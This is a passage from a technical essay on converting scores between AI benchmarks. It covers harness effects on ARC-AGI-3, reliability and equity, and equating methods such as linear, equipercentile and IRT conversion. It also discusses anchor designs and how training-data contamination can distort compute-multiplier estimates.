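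The developer of a benchmark can reasonably publish both numbers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard harness as a way to compare providers like for like, and the adapter as a test of what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. The question had already come up in July 2026, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the company's own harness had greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's new score of 38.3% was higher than the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI had not used the official test environment. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

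A leaderboard can include scores from different harnesses if they are clearly labelled, but a compute multiplier requires the baseline and the technique to be tested on the same harness. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard harness at its highest reasoning effort and 98.6% with the adapter. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in training compute, changing the harness would look like a 74-fold increase in compute, even though the model's weights were the same. That figure would matter only if the harness were the technique being tested.

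### Reliability and equity

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between test takers rather than chance. It depends on the test takers as well as the test. Suppose a group of models has true scores with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 200-item benchmark, chance adds a standard error of 2.8 points, so reliability is 5²/(5² + 2.8²), or 0.76. On a 10,000-item benchmark, the standard error is 0.4 points and reliability is 0.99. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 200-item benchmark would have a reliability of 0.98.

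Two benchmarks can therefore be almost equally reliable for a mixed group of small and large models but differ greatly in reliability for frontier models alone. Saturation makes this worse because it shrinks the real differences between scores. More items or repeated runs would help, within limits, but ARC Prize's policy is to use one run per model rather than an average.

Equity is the requirement that test takers should have no reason to prefer one test over the other. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, defined it strictly. For test takers of any given ability, the whole distribution of converted scores, not just the average, must be the same on both tests. Suppose a contract requires a score of 85%, and a model's true score is 83% on both a short benchmark and a long one. The model has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching 85% on 200 items and almost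 no chance on 10,000, so its developer would choose the short benchmark. The developer of a model with a true score of 87% would choose the long one.

If developers test a technique on several short benchmarks and report the best result, the reported compute multiplier will tend to be too high, even if every conversion between the benchmarks is right on average.

### Population invariance and symmetry

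A link is population invariant if estimating it from different groups of test takers gives the same result. For exams, the groups might be men and women, or students from different regions. For benchmarks, they could be models from different developers, or models with and without the technique.

Suppose the new benchmark is 2 logits harder than the old one for models that answer immediately, but only 1.2 logits harder for models trained to reason at length before answering, because long reasoning helps more on the new questions. The technique being tested is this reasoning training, and a model trained with it again scores 73.1% on the new benchmark with 10²⁴ FLOP. That score converts to 95.3% on the old benchmark using the first group's link, which gives N = 3.2, but to 90% using the second group's link, which gives N = 1.3.

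The second link better predicts what this model would score on the old benchmark. The multiplier of 3.2 is also correct, but for the new benchmark, because the first group's link is the right one for moving the baseline curve to that benchmark. The technique is worth more compute on one benchmark than on the other, so no single link can give a multiplier that is correct for both.

Symmetry means that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. Regression fails this requirement unless the correlation is perfect. Alignment meets it as long as the conversion keeps rising, which it cannot do where one of the tests has saturated. In ARC Prize's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard harness at medium reasoning effort and 59.3% at the second-highest level. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at both levels, so no formula could recover the standard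 score from the adapter score.

### Are the requirements too strict?

Lord proved in 1980 that his version of equity is almost impossible to satisfy. If one test is noisier than the other, converting its scores can't make the two score distributions match at every ability level. They match only if both tests are perfectly reliable, or if the tests are strictly parallel, meaning that a test taker of any ability has the same distribution of raw scores on both. No real test is perfectly reliable, and parallel tests need no conversion, so equating in Lord's sense is either impossible or unnecessary.

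Critics also find some of the requirements vague. There is no agreed cutoff for when two tests measure "the same construct", and one can always find some difference between two sets of questions. Population invariance is precise, but with enough data some pair of groups will almost certainly give slightly different links.

Holland and Dorans defend the requirements as a guide to judging whether two tests can be equated. It seems right to use them the same way for benchmarks, by asking how far a link falls short and whether the shortfall matters for the claim being made. On the running example's curve, a conversion that is wrong by half a logit could change a multiplier of 10 to as little as 5.6 or as much as 18, which still supports the claim that the technique is worth several times the compute. The same error could turn a multiplier of 1.3 into 0.73, which would make a helpful technique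 look harmful.

Scores can need converting even between two versions of a test from the same organization. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% success. Costa compared seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the test and found that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. This doesn't rule out equating, since an equating function may stretch a scale as well as shift it. But a forecaster who joined the two series without converting them would mistake part of the stretch for faster progress.

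### The strongest defensible link

The table gives the strongest link that each situation usually supports. A developer who can rerun the models on one benchmark with one harness should do that instead of linking scores, as long as the models don't score near the benchmark's floor or ceiling.

| Situation | Strongest defensible link | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of items written to one specification, of similar length, with the same harness | Equating | Use converted scores as if they came from the old set, adding the link's error to that of N |
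| A corrected version of a benchmark, with most items unchanged | Equating, if the link is the same for different groups of models | The same; rescoring saved answers to the shared items avoids the conversion |
| The same construct and harness, but a harder or much longer successor | Scale alignment | Compute N on the common scale for models like those used to estimate the link |
| Overlapping constructs, such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Scale alignment for a named group of models | Give N as a range across groups, and make no claim for techniques that target the difference between the tests |
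| Different constructs whose scores are correlated | Prediction | Give an expected score with its error, but no N |
| The same items with different harnesses, as on ARC-AGI-3 | Prediction, and only if the order of the models is mostly the same | Give an expected score; N requires a rerun with one harness |
| A score at the floor or ceiling of either benchmark | None at that score | Give at most a bound on N |

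## Calculating the conversion between two benchmarks

Suppose ten models were tested on both an old benchmark and its harder successor under the same conditions. In ascending order, they scored 68, 71, 75, 76, 77, 80, 83, 86, 88 and 96% on the old benchmark and 39, 43, 47, 50, 51, 52, 57, 62, 67 and 82% on the new one. The old scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8, and the new scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12. A developer wants to convert a baseline model's score on the old benchmark to the scale of the new one, where the technique was tested.

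Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, calls giving both tests to the same test takers a single-group design. Because the test takers are the same, any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the tests. If different models had taken each benchmark, the developer would also need an anchor, which is a set of questions given to both groups.

### Mean and linear conversion

The simplest method adds the difference between the two means to every score:

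y = x + μ_Y − μ_X,

where x is a score on the old benchmark and y its equivalent on the new one. Here that means subtracting 25 points, so 88 becomes 63 and 96 becomes 71. This is right only if the new benchmark is harder by the same number of points for every model. The ten models contradict that, since their scores span 28 points on the old benchmark and 43 on the new one.

Linear conversion, the formula used earlier to align two scales, matches the standard deviations as well:

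y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X) = 55 + 1.5(x − 80).

A score of 88 becomes 67, and 96 becomes 79. We now assume that the gap in difficulty changes at a constant rate along the scale.

The same line converts a perfect score of 100 to 85, but this result is unreliable. None of the ten models scored above 96, and the formula doesn't account for the old scale ending at 100, so any new score above 85 converts back to an impossible old one (91 becomes 104). Because the old benchmark is saturated at 100, two models with perfect scores on it might score 85% and 99% on the new one.

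### Equipercentile conversion and smoothing

Equipercentile conversion matches scores that have the same rank in the group:

y = G⁻¹(F(x)),

where F(x) is the share of models that scored x or lower on the old benchmark and G is the same function for the new one. The second-highest old score, 88, becomes the second-highest new score, 67, and 96 becomes 82. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship beyond the fact that it rises, so it can follow any bend.

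This method's drawback is noise. Albano points out that it estimates as many parameters as there are different scores on the test. In the example, going from 77 to 80 on the old benchmark adds 1 point on the new one, while going from 80 to 83 adds 5. This difference is probably due to the small number of models.

Testing programmes reduce the noise by smoothing. Loglinear presmoothing replaces the observed number of test takers at each score with a fitted curve,

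ln f(x) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + … + β_k x^k,

and then matches percentiles on the fitted distributions. A curve of degree k keeps the first k moments of the observed scores (mean, variance, skewness and so on). Kernel smoothing spreads each score out into a small bell curve, and postsmoothing draws a smooth line through the converted scores themselves.

With ten models, though, this method improves little on the linear conversion. At k = 2 the fitted distributions are close to normal, and matching the percentiles of two normal distributions gives the linear conversion again. A higher k would require estimating skewness, which is hard to do with only ten models.

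Smoothing also leaves the conversion of a perfect score undetermined. No model scored above 96 on the old benchmark, so a score of 100 is at the 100th percentile, but so is every score from 82 up on the new benchmark. Any new score from 82 to 100 therefore satisfies the formula, and the software picks one by convention.

### Linear conversion on logits

Applying the linear formula to logits instead of percentages keeps its economy and respects the ends of the scale. The ten models' old logits have a mean of 1.51 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and their new logits 0.23 and 0.54, so

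logit(y) = 0.23 + 0.81 × (logit(x) − 1.51).

The table compares the four methods.

| Old score | Mean | Linear | Equipercentile | Linear on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 53 |
| 88 | 63 | 67 | 67 | 65 |
| 96 | 71 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| 100 | 75 | 85 | 82 to 100 | 100 |

All the methods except the mean conversion, which gives 63, agree to within 3 points in the middle of the scale, but they differ more near the top. If the baseline gains 2 logits on the new benchmark for each tenfold increase in compute, converting its 96% to 79% instead of 83% would multiply N by about 1.3, and converting it to 71% would multiply N by 2.2.

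The formula always converts 100% to 100%, because the logit of 100% is infinite, so this result tells us nothing about the benchmarks. Converting a bound is more useful. If a model gets all 500 items of a benchmark right, its true score is at least 99.4%, with 95% confidence, which this line converts to at least 96% on the new benchmark. This bound still assumes that the line stays straight beyond the best shared model and that the answer key has no mistakes.

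### IRT true-score conversion

The methods so far use only total scores. IRT uses the answers to individual items, and converts scores by way of ability. Sansivieri describes the method in a doctoral thesis. It relies on the test characteristic curve, the sum of the items' response curves. Divided by the number of items, this is the benchmark's own response curve:

T(θ) = (1/n) Σ P_i(θ).

To convert an old score x, the developer finds the ability at which T_old(θ) = x and reads off T_new(θ).

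Suppose half the items on the old benchmark have a difficulty of −2 and half have 0, half the items on the new benchmark have a difficulty of 0 and half have 2, and every item has a discrimination of 1. A model with ability 2 has an expected score of 93% on the old benchmark and 69% on the new one, so 93% on the old benchmark converts to 69% on the new one. In the same way, 69% converts to 31% and 99% to 93%.

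If the IRT model is right, this conversion depends on the items rather than on the particular group of models. That is a strong condition, because a single ability has to account for success on both benchmarks and the response curves need the correct shape. Extreme scores also remain a problem, since no finite ability gives a score of 100% or a score below the guessing rate.

A variant, IRT observed-score conversion, uses the fitted curves to predict the distribution of scores a common population would get on each test, including chance variation. It then matches scores that fall at the same percentile.

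Both variants need the two sets of items on one ability scale, and separate fits don't provide that. An IRT scale has no natural zero or unit, because replacing every ability θ with Aθ + B, every difficulty b with Ab + B and every discrimination a with a/A leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software usually fixes the scale by giving the models in each fit a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so fits to different sets of models produce different scales.

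The mean/sigma method finds A and B from items that appear in both fits:

A = σ(b_old)/σ(b_new), B = μ(b_old) − A·μ(b_new).

For example, if three common items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit and −2, −0.8 and 0.4 in the new one, then A = 0.83 and B = 0.67. A model with ability 1 on the new scale has ability 1.5 on the old scale. If the fits share models instead of items, a developer can use the models' abilities in the same formulas.

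One badly estimated item can distort this calculation. Suppose a fourth common item, which hardly any model solves, has an estimated difficulty of 5 in the old fit and 9 in the new one. Then A falls to 0.53, and the model's converted ability drops from 1.5 to 0.9.

The Stocking-Lord method is less sensitive because it compares expected scores. It chooses A and B to minimise

Σ_q [T_old(θ_q) − T_new(θ_q; A, B)]²

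over a grid of abilities θ_q, where both curves cover only the common items and the second uses the new fit's parameters after rescaling. Whether the fourth item's difficulty is 5 or 9 barely matters here, since a model with an ability of 2 or less has under a 5% chance of solving it in either case. Developers can avoid the alignment step by fitting all the answers together.

### A comparison of 69 methods on 1,000 exams

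In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) tested 69 methods and variants on real data from 1,000 exams run by Cambridge's exam boards, each with at least 5,000 candidates. They split each exam's questions at random into two forms with some questions in common, then split the candidates into two groups and kept each group's answers to one form only. Because every candidate had answered all the questions, Benton and Carroll could calculate the correct conversion from the full data and measure how far each method's result was from it.

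They repeated this in 60 scenarios, combining five sample sizes (50 to 2,000 candidates per form), four lengths of the shared set of questions (18 to 40% of each form) and three differences in ability between the groups. The table gives the best method and its mean error, as a percentage of the maximum mark, for the scenarios where a quarter of each form was shared.

| Candidates per form | Groups of equal ability | Groups about 0.4 standard deviations apart |
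|---|---|---|
| 50 | Odds-transform, 2.08 | Odds-transform, 2.55 |
| 100 | Odds-transform, 1.65 | Rasch, 2.07 |
| 500 | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.87 | IRT with varying discrimination, 1.18 |
| 1,000 | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.64 | IRT with varying discrimination, 0.92 |
| 2,000 | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.44 | IRT with varying discrimination, 0.81 |

The Rasch model is the version of IRT in which all items have the same discrimination. Benton and Carroll invented odds-transform equating, which maps zero to zero, the maximum to the maximum and the mean to the mean, along a curve that always rises. It does this by multiplying the odds of every score by a constant, which is a shift on the logit scale.

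Simple methods therefore did best with small samples, and flexible ones did best with 500 or more candidates. Two closely related IRT models with varying discrimination, fitted to both forms at once, came first in 23 of the 60 scenarios, but they sometimes gave very poor results with 50 or 100 candidates. Smoothed equipercentile conversion did better than the unsmoothed kind in every scenario. For each of 47 of the 69 methods, including mean conversion and leaving the scores unchanged, there was a single other method that did better in all 60 scenarios.

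The choice among the better methods made little difference, with the top three often within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch model as a good default. They also checked accuracy at 20% and 80% of the maximum mark, where mean and linear conversion did worse because a straight line cannot fit a relationship that curves near the ends of the mark range.

### What carries over to a few dozen models

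An error of 2 points is tolerable in most exams, but its effect on a compute multiplier N depends on the score at which it occurs. If the baseline curve rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the error changes N by a factor of about 1.2 at a score of 88% and about 1.7 at 95%.

Benton and Carroll's smallest sample was 50 candidates per form, which is more models than most pairs of benchmarks share. The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because shared models are worth more than separate groups. For n test takers who sat both tests, with normally distributed scores that have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a linear conversion is approximately

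σ_Y²(1 − ρ)(2 + (1 + ρ)z²)/n,

where z is the distance of the score from the mean in standard deviations. With the example's ten models and a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is 1.2 points at the mean and 2.7 points at an old score of 96. Two separate random groups with no common questions would need 200 test takers each to match the precision at the mean. High correlations are common between benchmarks, so ten shared models can support a usable linear conversion near the middle of their range.

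This calculation treats the models as independent draws from one population, but ten models from three families provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Conditions in the exam study were also easier than in practice, because both forms always came from the same exam, whereas a successor benchmark may test something different. The results hardly changed when Benton and Carroll looked only at pairs of forms that differed substantially in difficulty, but that check doesn't cover a change of content.

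For a few dozen models, a shift or a straight line on the logit scale seems the best choice, or the Rasch model if item-level answers are available. Exam programmes with small samples can also use the synthetic function, which averages a conventional conversion with the identity (the conversion that leaves scores unchanged). NCME's bibliography *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) lists a paper that applies this function to small-sample equating. The identity is a sensible starting point for exam forms designed to be equally hard, but not for a successor benchmark that is 25 points harder. A developer could instead pull the slope on the logit scale toward 1, which assumes that the new benchmark is harder by the same number of logits for every model unless the data clearly show otherwise.

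### How little six or seven models can show

The links that Costa fitted, from MMLU to MMLU-Pro and from version 1.0 to 1.1 of METR's time horizon, rest on six and seven shared systems. The slope of the MMLU link depends on the scale:

| Scale of the scores | Slope of MMLU-Pro on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar S-curve, based on the normal distribution) | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
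| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

These are four descriptions of the same six points. If a new benchmark is harder by exactly 1.19 logits for every model, an old score of 80 becomes 55 and an old score of 90 becomes 73. The slope between those two pairs of scores is 1 in logits, about 1.8 in percentage points and about 2.4 in logarithms. A slope of 1.98 is therefore not evidence that MMLU-Pro measures progress twice as finely. The logit and probit lines have the advantage of staying between 0 and 100%, but as Costa notes, that doesn't make either one correct.

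For METR's time horizon, each doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, which is a slope of 1.21 on a log₂ scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A time horizon that doubles every six months on the old version would double every five months on the new one (4.3 to 5.9 months across the interval). Leaving out each system in turn gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, so no single system is responsible for the result.

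Costa also calculated that each sample has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and would probably miss a much smaller difference. Detecting a 10% difference with the same noise and spread of scores would take 31 shared systems for the time horizon and 23 for MMLU. The MMLU slope of 0.98 therefore doesn't establish that the two tests differ only by a shift. If the true slope were 25% higher or lower, the conversion would be off by half a logit for a score 2 logits above the shared models' mean, which would change N by a factor of 1.8 on the running example's curve.

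Precision improves with more models or a wider spread in their scores. The standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to that spread, so doubling the spread helps as much as having four times as many models. Costa recommends choosing shared systems deliberately, from across the old score range and from different model families.

These slopes come from ordinary regression, which treats the old scores as free of error and so tends to make the slope too shallow. Costa lists this as a limitation and would prefer a method that allows for error in both scores. The effect is small here. The published interval implies a correlation of about 0.99 for the time horizon, and dividing the slope by that correlation raises it from 1.21 to 1.22. Costa also describes the MMLU comparison as a stress test rather than an equating study.

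The links were part of a wider audit of a selected sample of 62 AI systems, which used only public evidence up to August 2026. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Even with a perfect link between benchmarks, outside researchers cannot plot a scaling curve without knowing the training compute.

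### Can IRT work with few models and many items?

Exam boards fit IRT models to the answers of thousands of candidates on a few dozen questions. Benchmark researchers often have a few dozen AI models and thousands of items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

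Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Model abilities are often not normally distributed. For example, a leaderboard may contain a cluster of small open models and a cluster of frontier models, with few in between. Wrongly assuming a normal distribution can bias the estimates, according to the article on *IRTest*, a software package for data like this.

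*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) explains how estimates of item parameters fail. If almost every model gets an item wrong, its estimated difficulty grows toward infinity, as with the fourth item in the mean/sigma example. Its estimated discrimination does the same if every model above average gets the item right and every model below average gets it wrong. Both patterns are common by chance in small groups of models.

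Researchers disagree about how many models are needed to estimate item difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 are enough for stable estimates if they cover a wide range of capability. The paper's convergence checks show that the fitting algorithm settled on an answer, but not that the answer is accurate. If each of 12 models answers an item once, the standard error of its difficulty in the Rasch model is at least 0.58 logits, even if the item's difficulty exactly matches every model's ability. With 30 models, it is at least 0.37. Testing each model repeatedly reduces the randomness in its results, but doesn't show how other models would do.

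A large set of models can also be less varied than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these covered only 50 combinations of base model family and size. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. Both halves contained the same families, though, so the correlation is weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model.

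Converting scores requires less accurate IRT difficulty estimates than diagnosing individual items does. The test characteristic curve averages over all the items, so independent errors in their difficulties mostly cancel. With 500 items, errors of 0.58 logits each would move the average difficulty by only about 0.03 logits. Errors shared across items don't cancel, so if most of the AI models used to estimate the difficulties had extra training in mathematics, all the mathematics items would look too easy.

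*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor recovery of item parameters with 30 test takers and advise researchers to check their own case by simulation. The researcher fits the IRT model, generates artificial answers from the fitted parameters, fits the model again to those answers and compares the new estimates with the parameters that generated them. Bulut did this kind of check for coding agents, simulating leaderboards with 27 or 54 agents and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

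The model was a form of Rasch model with no discriminations to estimate, which probably helped. On real results from 166 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, a model with varying discrimination fitted better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with the Rasch ones, so using the simpler model changes the ranking of agents very little.

However, a correlation is the wrong final check for a conversion, because it stays the same if the whole scale is stretched by 25%. A developer who wants a compute multiplier, N, should convert scores with the refitted curves from the simulation and record how far the resulting N is from its true value.

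## Choosing anchors: common questions and common models

When no model has been tested on both benchmarks, linking their scores requires an anchor, and choosing a poor anchor can distort the results more than choosing a poor formula.

### Three ways to collect the data

Moses describes three main designs. In the single-group design, the same group takes both tests, as the ten models did in the last example. In the randomly equivalent groups design, each test taker is randomly assigned one of the two tests, so any difference between the two averages comes from the tests, apart from sampling noise. In the nonequivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design, two groups that may differ in ability take one test each, and both groups also answer the anchor.

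The single-group design suits AI models better than people. Students who sit two exams in a row get tired or learn from the first one. Earlier questions don't affect a model's later answers as long as the evaluator clears its context between questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that models have no fatigue or practice effects, so every model can answer every item.

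Random groups are less useful, because they need hundreds of test takers and there are rarely more than a few dozen suitable models. A benchmark's owner can randomize the items instead. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the owner splits 500 items at random into a public half and a private half, the average difficulties of the halves will typically differ by about 0.13 logits. That may be close enough to compare scores on the two halves without converting them.

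The single-group design can't be used when the models or the items are unavailable. Companies withdraw old models from service, and benchmark owners keep items private to prevent leaks. Published scores are also incomplete. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible scores exist. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 have scores on all five of its core benchmarks. The early models lack scores on newer tests such as GPQA, and the late ones often lack scores on older tests such as HellaSwag. Overlap is therefore scarcest between distant generations of models, where it matters most for a long scaling curve.

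*Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) describes how exam programmes without an anchor sometimes use background information about the test takers, such as school grades. The obvious equivalent for AI models is training compute, but a developer can't use it to estimate a compute multiplier, because treating models with equal compute as equally able assumes that every recipe has a multiplier of 1.

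### Linking through an anchor, step by step

Suppose 12 older models took the old benchmark and an anchor, and 12 newer models took the new benchmark and the same anchor. Their average scores, in logits, were:

| Group | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 1.0 | – | 0 |
| Newer models | – | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, and each benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the anchor. The newer models score 1.5 logits higher on the anchor on average, so comparing only the benchmark averages, which differ by 0.5 logits, underestimates how much harder the new benchmark is.

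Chaining converts scores in two steps. In the older group, a model that scores x on the old benchmark has the same standing as one that scores a = x − 1 on the anchor. In the newer group, a model that scores a on the anchor has the same standing as one that scores y = a − 1 on the new benchmark. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = x − 2, so the new benchmark is 2 logits harder than the old one.

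Poststratification estimates how a combined group of older and newer models would have done on both tests:

1. Fit a regression in the older group to predict old-benchmark scores from the anchor: x̂ = 1 + 0.9a.
2. Apply it to the newer models. Their average anchor score of 1.5 gives a predicted average of 2.35 on the old benchmark.
3. Do the reverse for the older models, using a regression from the newer group. Their predicted average on the new benchmark is −0.85.
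4. Average the two groups on each benchmark, here with equal weights. The combined group scores 1.675 on the old benchmark and −0.175 on the new one, a difference of 1.85 logits.

(The full method reweights the whole distribution of scores at each anchor score, but the principle is the same.)

The two answers differ by (1 − r) times the ability gap between the groups, where r is the correlation between the anchor and the benchmarks. Here the difference is 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15 logits. On a baseline curve that rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, this would change the multiplier N by a factor of 1.2. If r were 0.7, the factor would be 1.7.

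Each method depends on an assumption about unobserved scores. Chaining assumes that the link from the old benchmark to the anchor would be the same for the newer models as for the older ones. Poststratification assumes that older and newer models with the same anchor score would have the same distribution of scores on the old benchmark. Both methods also make the corresponding assumption about the older models and the new benchmark. The anchor data can't test these assumptions, but scores from even a few models run on both benchmarks would provide a check.

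Moses summarizes several studies in which poststratification had less error when the groups were similar and chaining had less when they were not. Successive generations of AI models usually differ a lot, so chaining is the better default. Poststratification relies on regression, so when the anchor is imperfect, it treats part of the newer models' real advantage as noise.

Several chains may also link the same two tests. Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* gives simulated results for four tests, A to D, where each student took two. Based on the average scores of students who took both A and B, B is 0.83 marks harder than A. Linking them through C instead gives an estimate of 0.12 marks easier, and the other three chains give estimates from 0.52 marks easier to 0.85 harder. Benton fits adjustments for all the tests together, giving more weight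 to pairs that more students took, and estimates that B is 0.67 marks harder. His extended method also adjusts the spread of the scores. Fitting all the tests together would suit published benchmark results, where two benchmarks may have only three models in common but each share ten with a third benchmark.

### What the anchor should contain

An internal anchor is part of both tests and counts toward both scores, like the unchanged problems in the two versions of FrontierMath. An external anchor is a separate set of items. Internal anchors usually correlate more strongly with the tests, but external anchors are more flexible, and a benchmark owner can keep one private for years while publishing everything else.

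In either case, Moses recommends that the anchor represent the full test in content and average difficulty. Suppose both benchmarks are half mathematics and half history, but the anchor is all mathematics. If newer models have gained 2 logits in mathematics and 1 in history, the anchor shows a gain of 2 logits, although the average gain across both subjects is 1.5. The new benchmark then looks half a logit harder than it is, which inflates N by a factor of 1.8.

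No anchor can match the difficulty of both a benchmark and a much harder successor. A reasonable compromise is to choose items of intermediate difficulty, which the older models sometimes solve and the newer ones sometimes fail.

The traditional minimum length for an anchor, 20 items or 20% of the test, comes from exams with large numbers of candidates. With 12 models per group and success rates near 50%, chance variation in the answers gives the estimated ability gap between the groups a standard error of about 0.18 logits for a 20-item anchor and 0.08 for a 100-item anchor.

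### Anchor items for language models

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues apply an exam technique called fixed parameter calibration to collections of benchmarks that grow over time. They fit an IRT model with several ability dimensions to the first dataset, using a group of reference models. They then group similar items, choose the most representative item from each group as an anchor, and freeze the anchors' parameters. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its item parameters while holding the old anchors fixed, then choose new anchors from it. A new model answers only the anchors, and they use those answers to predict its score on each full dataset. Refitting everything at each step would shift the scale, so earlier ability estimates would no longer be comparable with later ones.

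They tested this on 395 models with six datasets, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed stable as they added more datasets to the chain. The advantage over simpler sampling was modest at that size. On the six datasets, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for 100 random items.

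The choice of anchors mattered more. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors, because those items covered only a narrow part of the range. On the six datasets, results were unstable with 25 reference models and about 100 were needed, though 25 were enough for MMLU.

An average error of 2 to 3 points is small for a leaderboard but not always for a compute multiplier. On the running example's curve, an error of 2.5 points changes N by a factor of about 1.1 at a score of 50% and 1.4 at 90%.

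*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses far fewer reference models but tests them more heavily. Nine models attempted each item 40 times, and a Rasch model placed the items on a scale for each of four behaviours, such as following instructions with constraints. Leaving out one reference model at a time moved the typical item's estimated difficulty by about 0.1 logits, and some items' by 0.5. These shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce, so the difficulties depend somewhat on which models are in the group. The errors largely cancelled across items, and no model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.08 logits.

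The scale was less reliable for models outside the range of the nine reference models. Wang and colleagues compared estimates from a short adaptive test with estimates from the full set of anchors. The two differed by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average for new models within the range, but by about 0.4 to 0.7 logits in three of the four categories for models outside it. To extend the scale, the researchers generate items that the new model passes about half the time, have the nine reference models attempt them, and estimate the items' difficulty with the old anchors fixed.

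This extension is less reliable when a new model is much stronger than the reference models. On refusing harmful requests, the best reference model had an ability of 1.05 and one new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had 3.60. If the Rasch model is right, the best reference model should pass about 3 of 40 attempts at an item that Falcon passes half the time, so the difficulty estimates for the new items rest on very few successes. After the extension, Falcon's estimate fell to 3.28. A benchmark developer could avoid much of this problem by adding stronger models to the reference group as they appear.

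### Models as anchors

Li and colleagues use shared models instead of shared items. Fitting a detailed IRT model to thousands of items at once is slow, so they divide each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items and fit each subset separately. For HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, they split 5,600 items into 50 subsets and used answers from 3,467 models. Because the same models answered every subset, the researchers could use the models' abilities to put all the subsets on one scale with the mean/sigma method.

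This is close to an ideal case, with thousands of models and no missing answers. To test how well item parameters carry over to newer models, the researchers estimated the parameters for ARC, a science benchmark, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random, so a set of anchor models needs new members too.

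Open-weight models make convenient anchors because anyone can store a copy and run it on future benchmarks. The evaluator should also save the prompts, the harness and the sampling settings. For closed models, it is safest to run candidate anchor items before the company withdraws the model.

### How anchors fail

If anchor items leak into the training data of newer models, those models look more able than they are. The new benchmark then looks too hard, the converted baseline scores come out too low, and N comes out too high.

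*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) measures leaks by comparing each model's accuracy on the original items and on paraphrases, because memorizing the original wording helps only on the originals. Xiao and Cheng checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. Training on the test set widened the gap by 18.7 points on average, while training only on the legitimate training data left it about the same.

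Among 47 public models, rankings on the originals and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for compute multipliers, which depend on the distances between models' scores. If leaks raised every newer model's anchor score from 80% to 83.5%, the models' order might not change, but the link would be off by about 0.23 logits and N by a factor of 1.3.

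Paraphrasing made HellaSwag harder for all models. Even clean models scored 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng subtract a clean model's gap. The method also cannot detect models that trained on the paraphrases, but testing on newly written items can.

A simpler approach is to compare models trained before and after a benchmark's release, but this can't separate the effect of leaks from differences in ability. In one dataset of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model trained before their release. In a larger dataset, the few such models were so weak that the estimated effect of leaks on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, switched between positive and negative depending on the averaging method.

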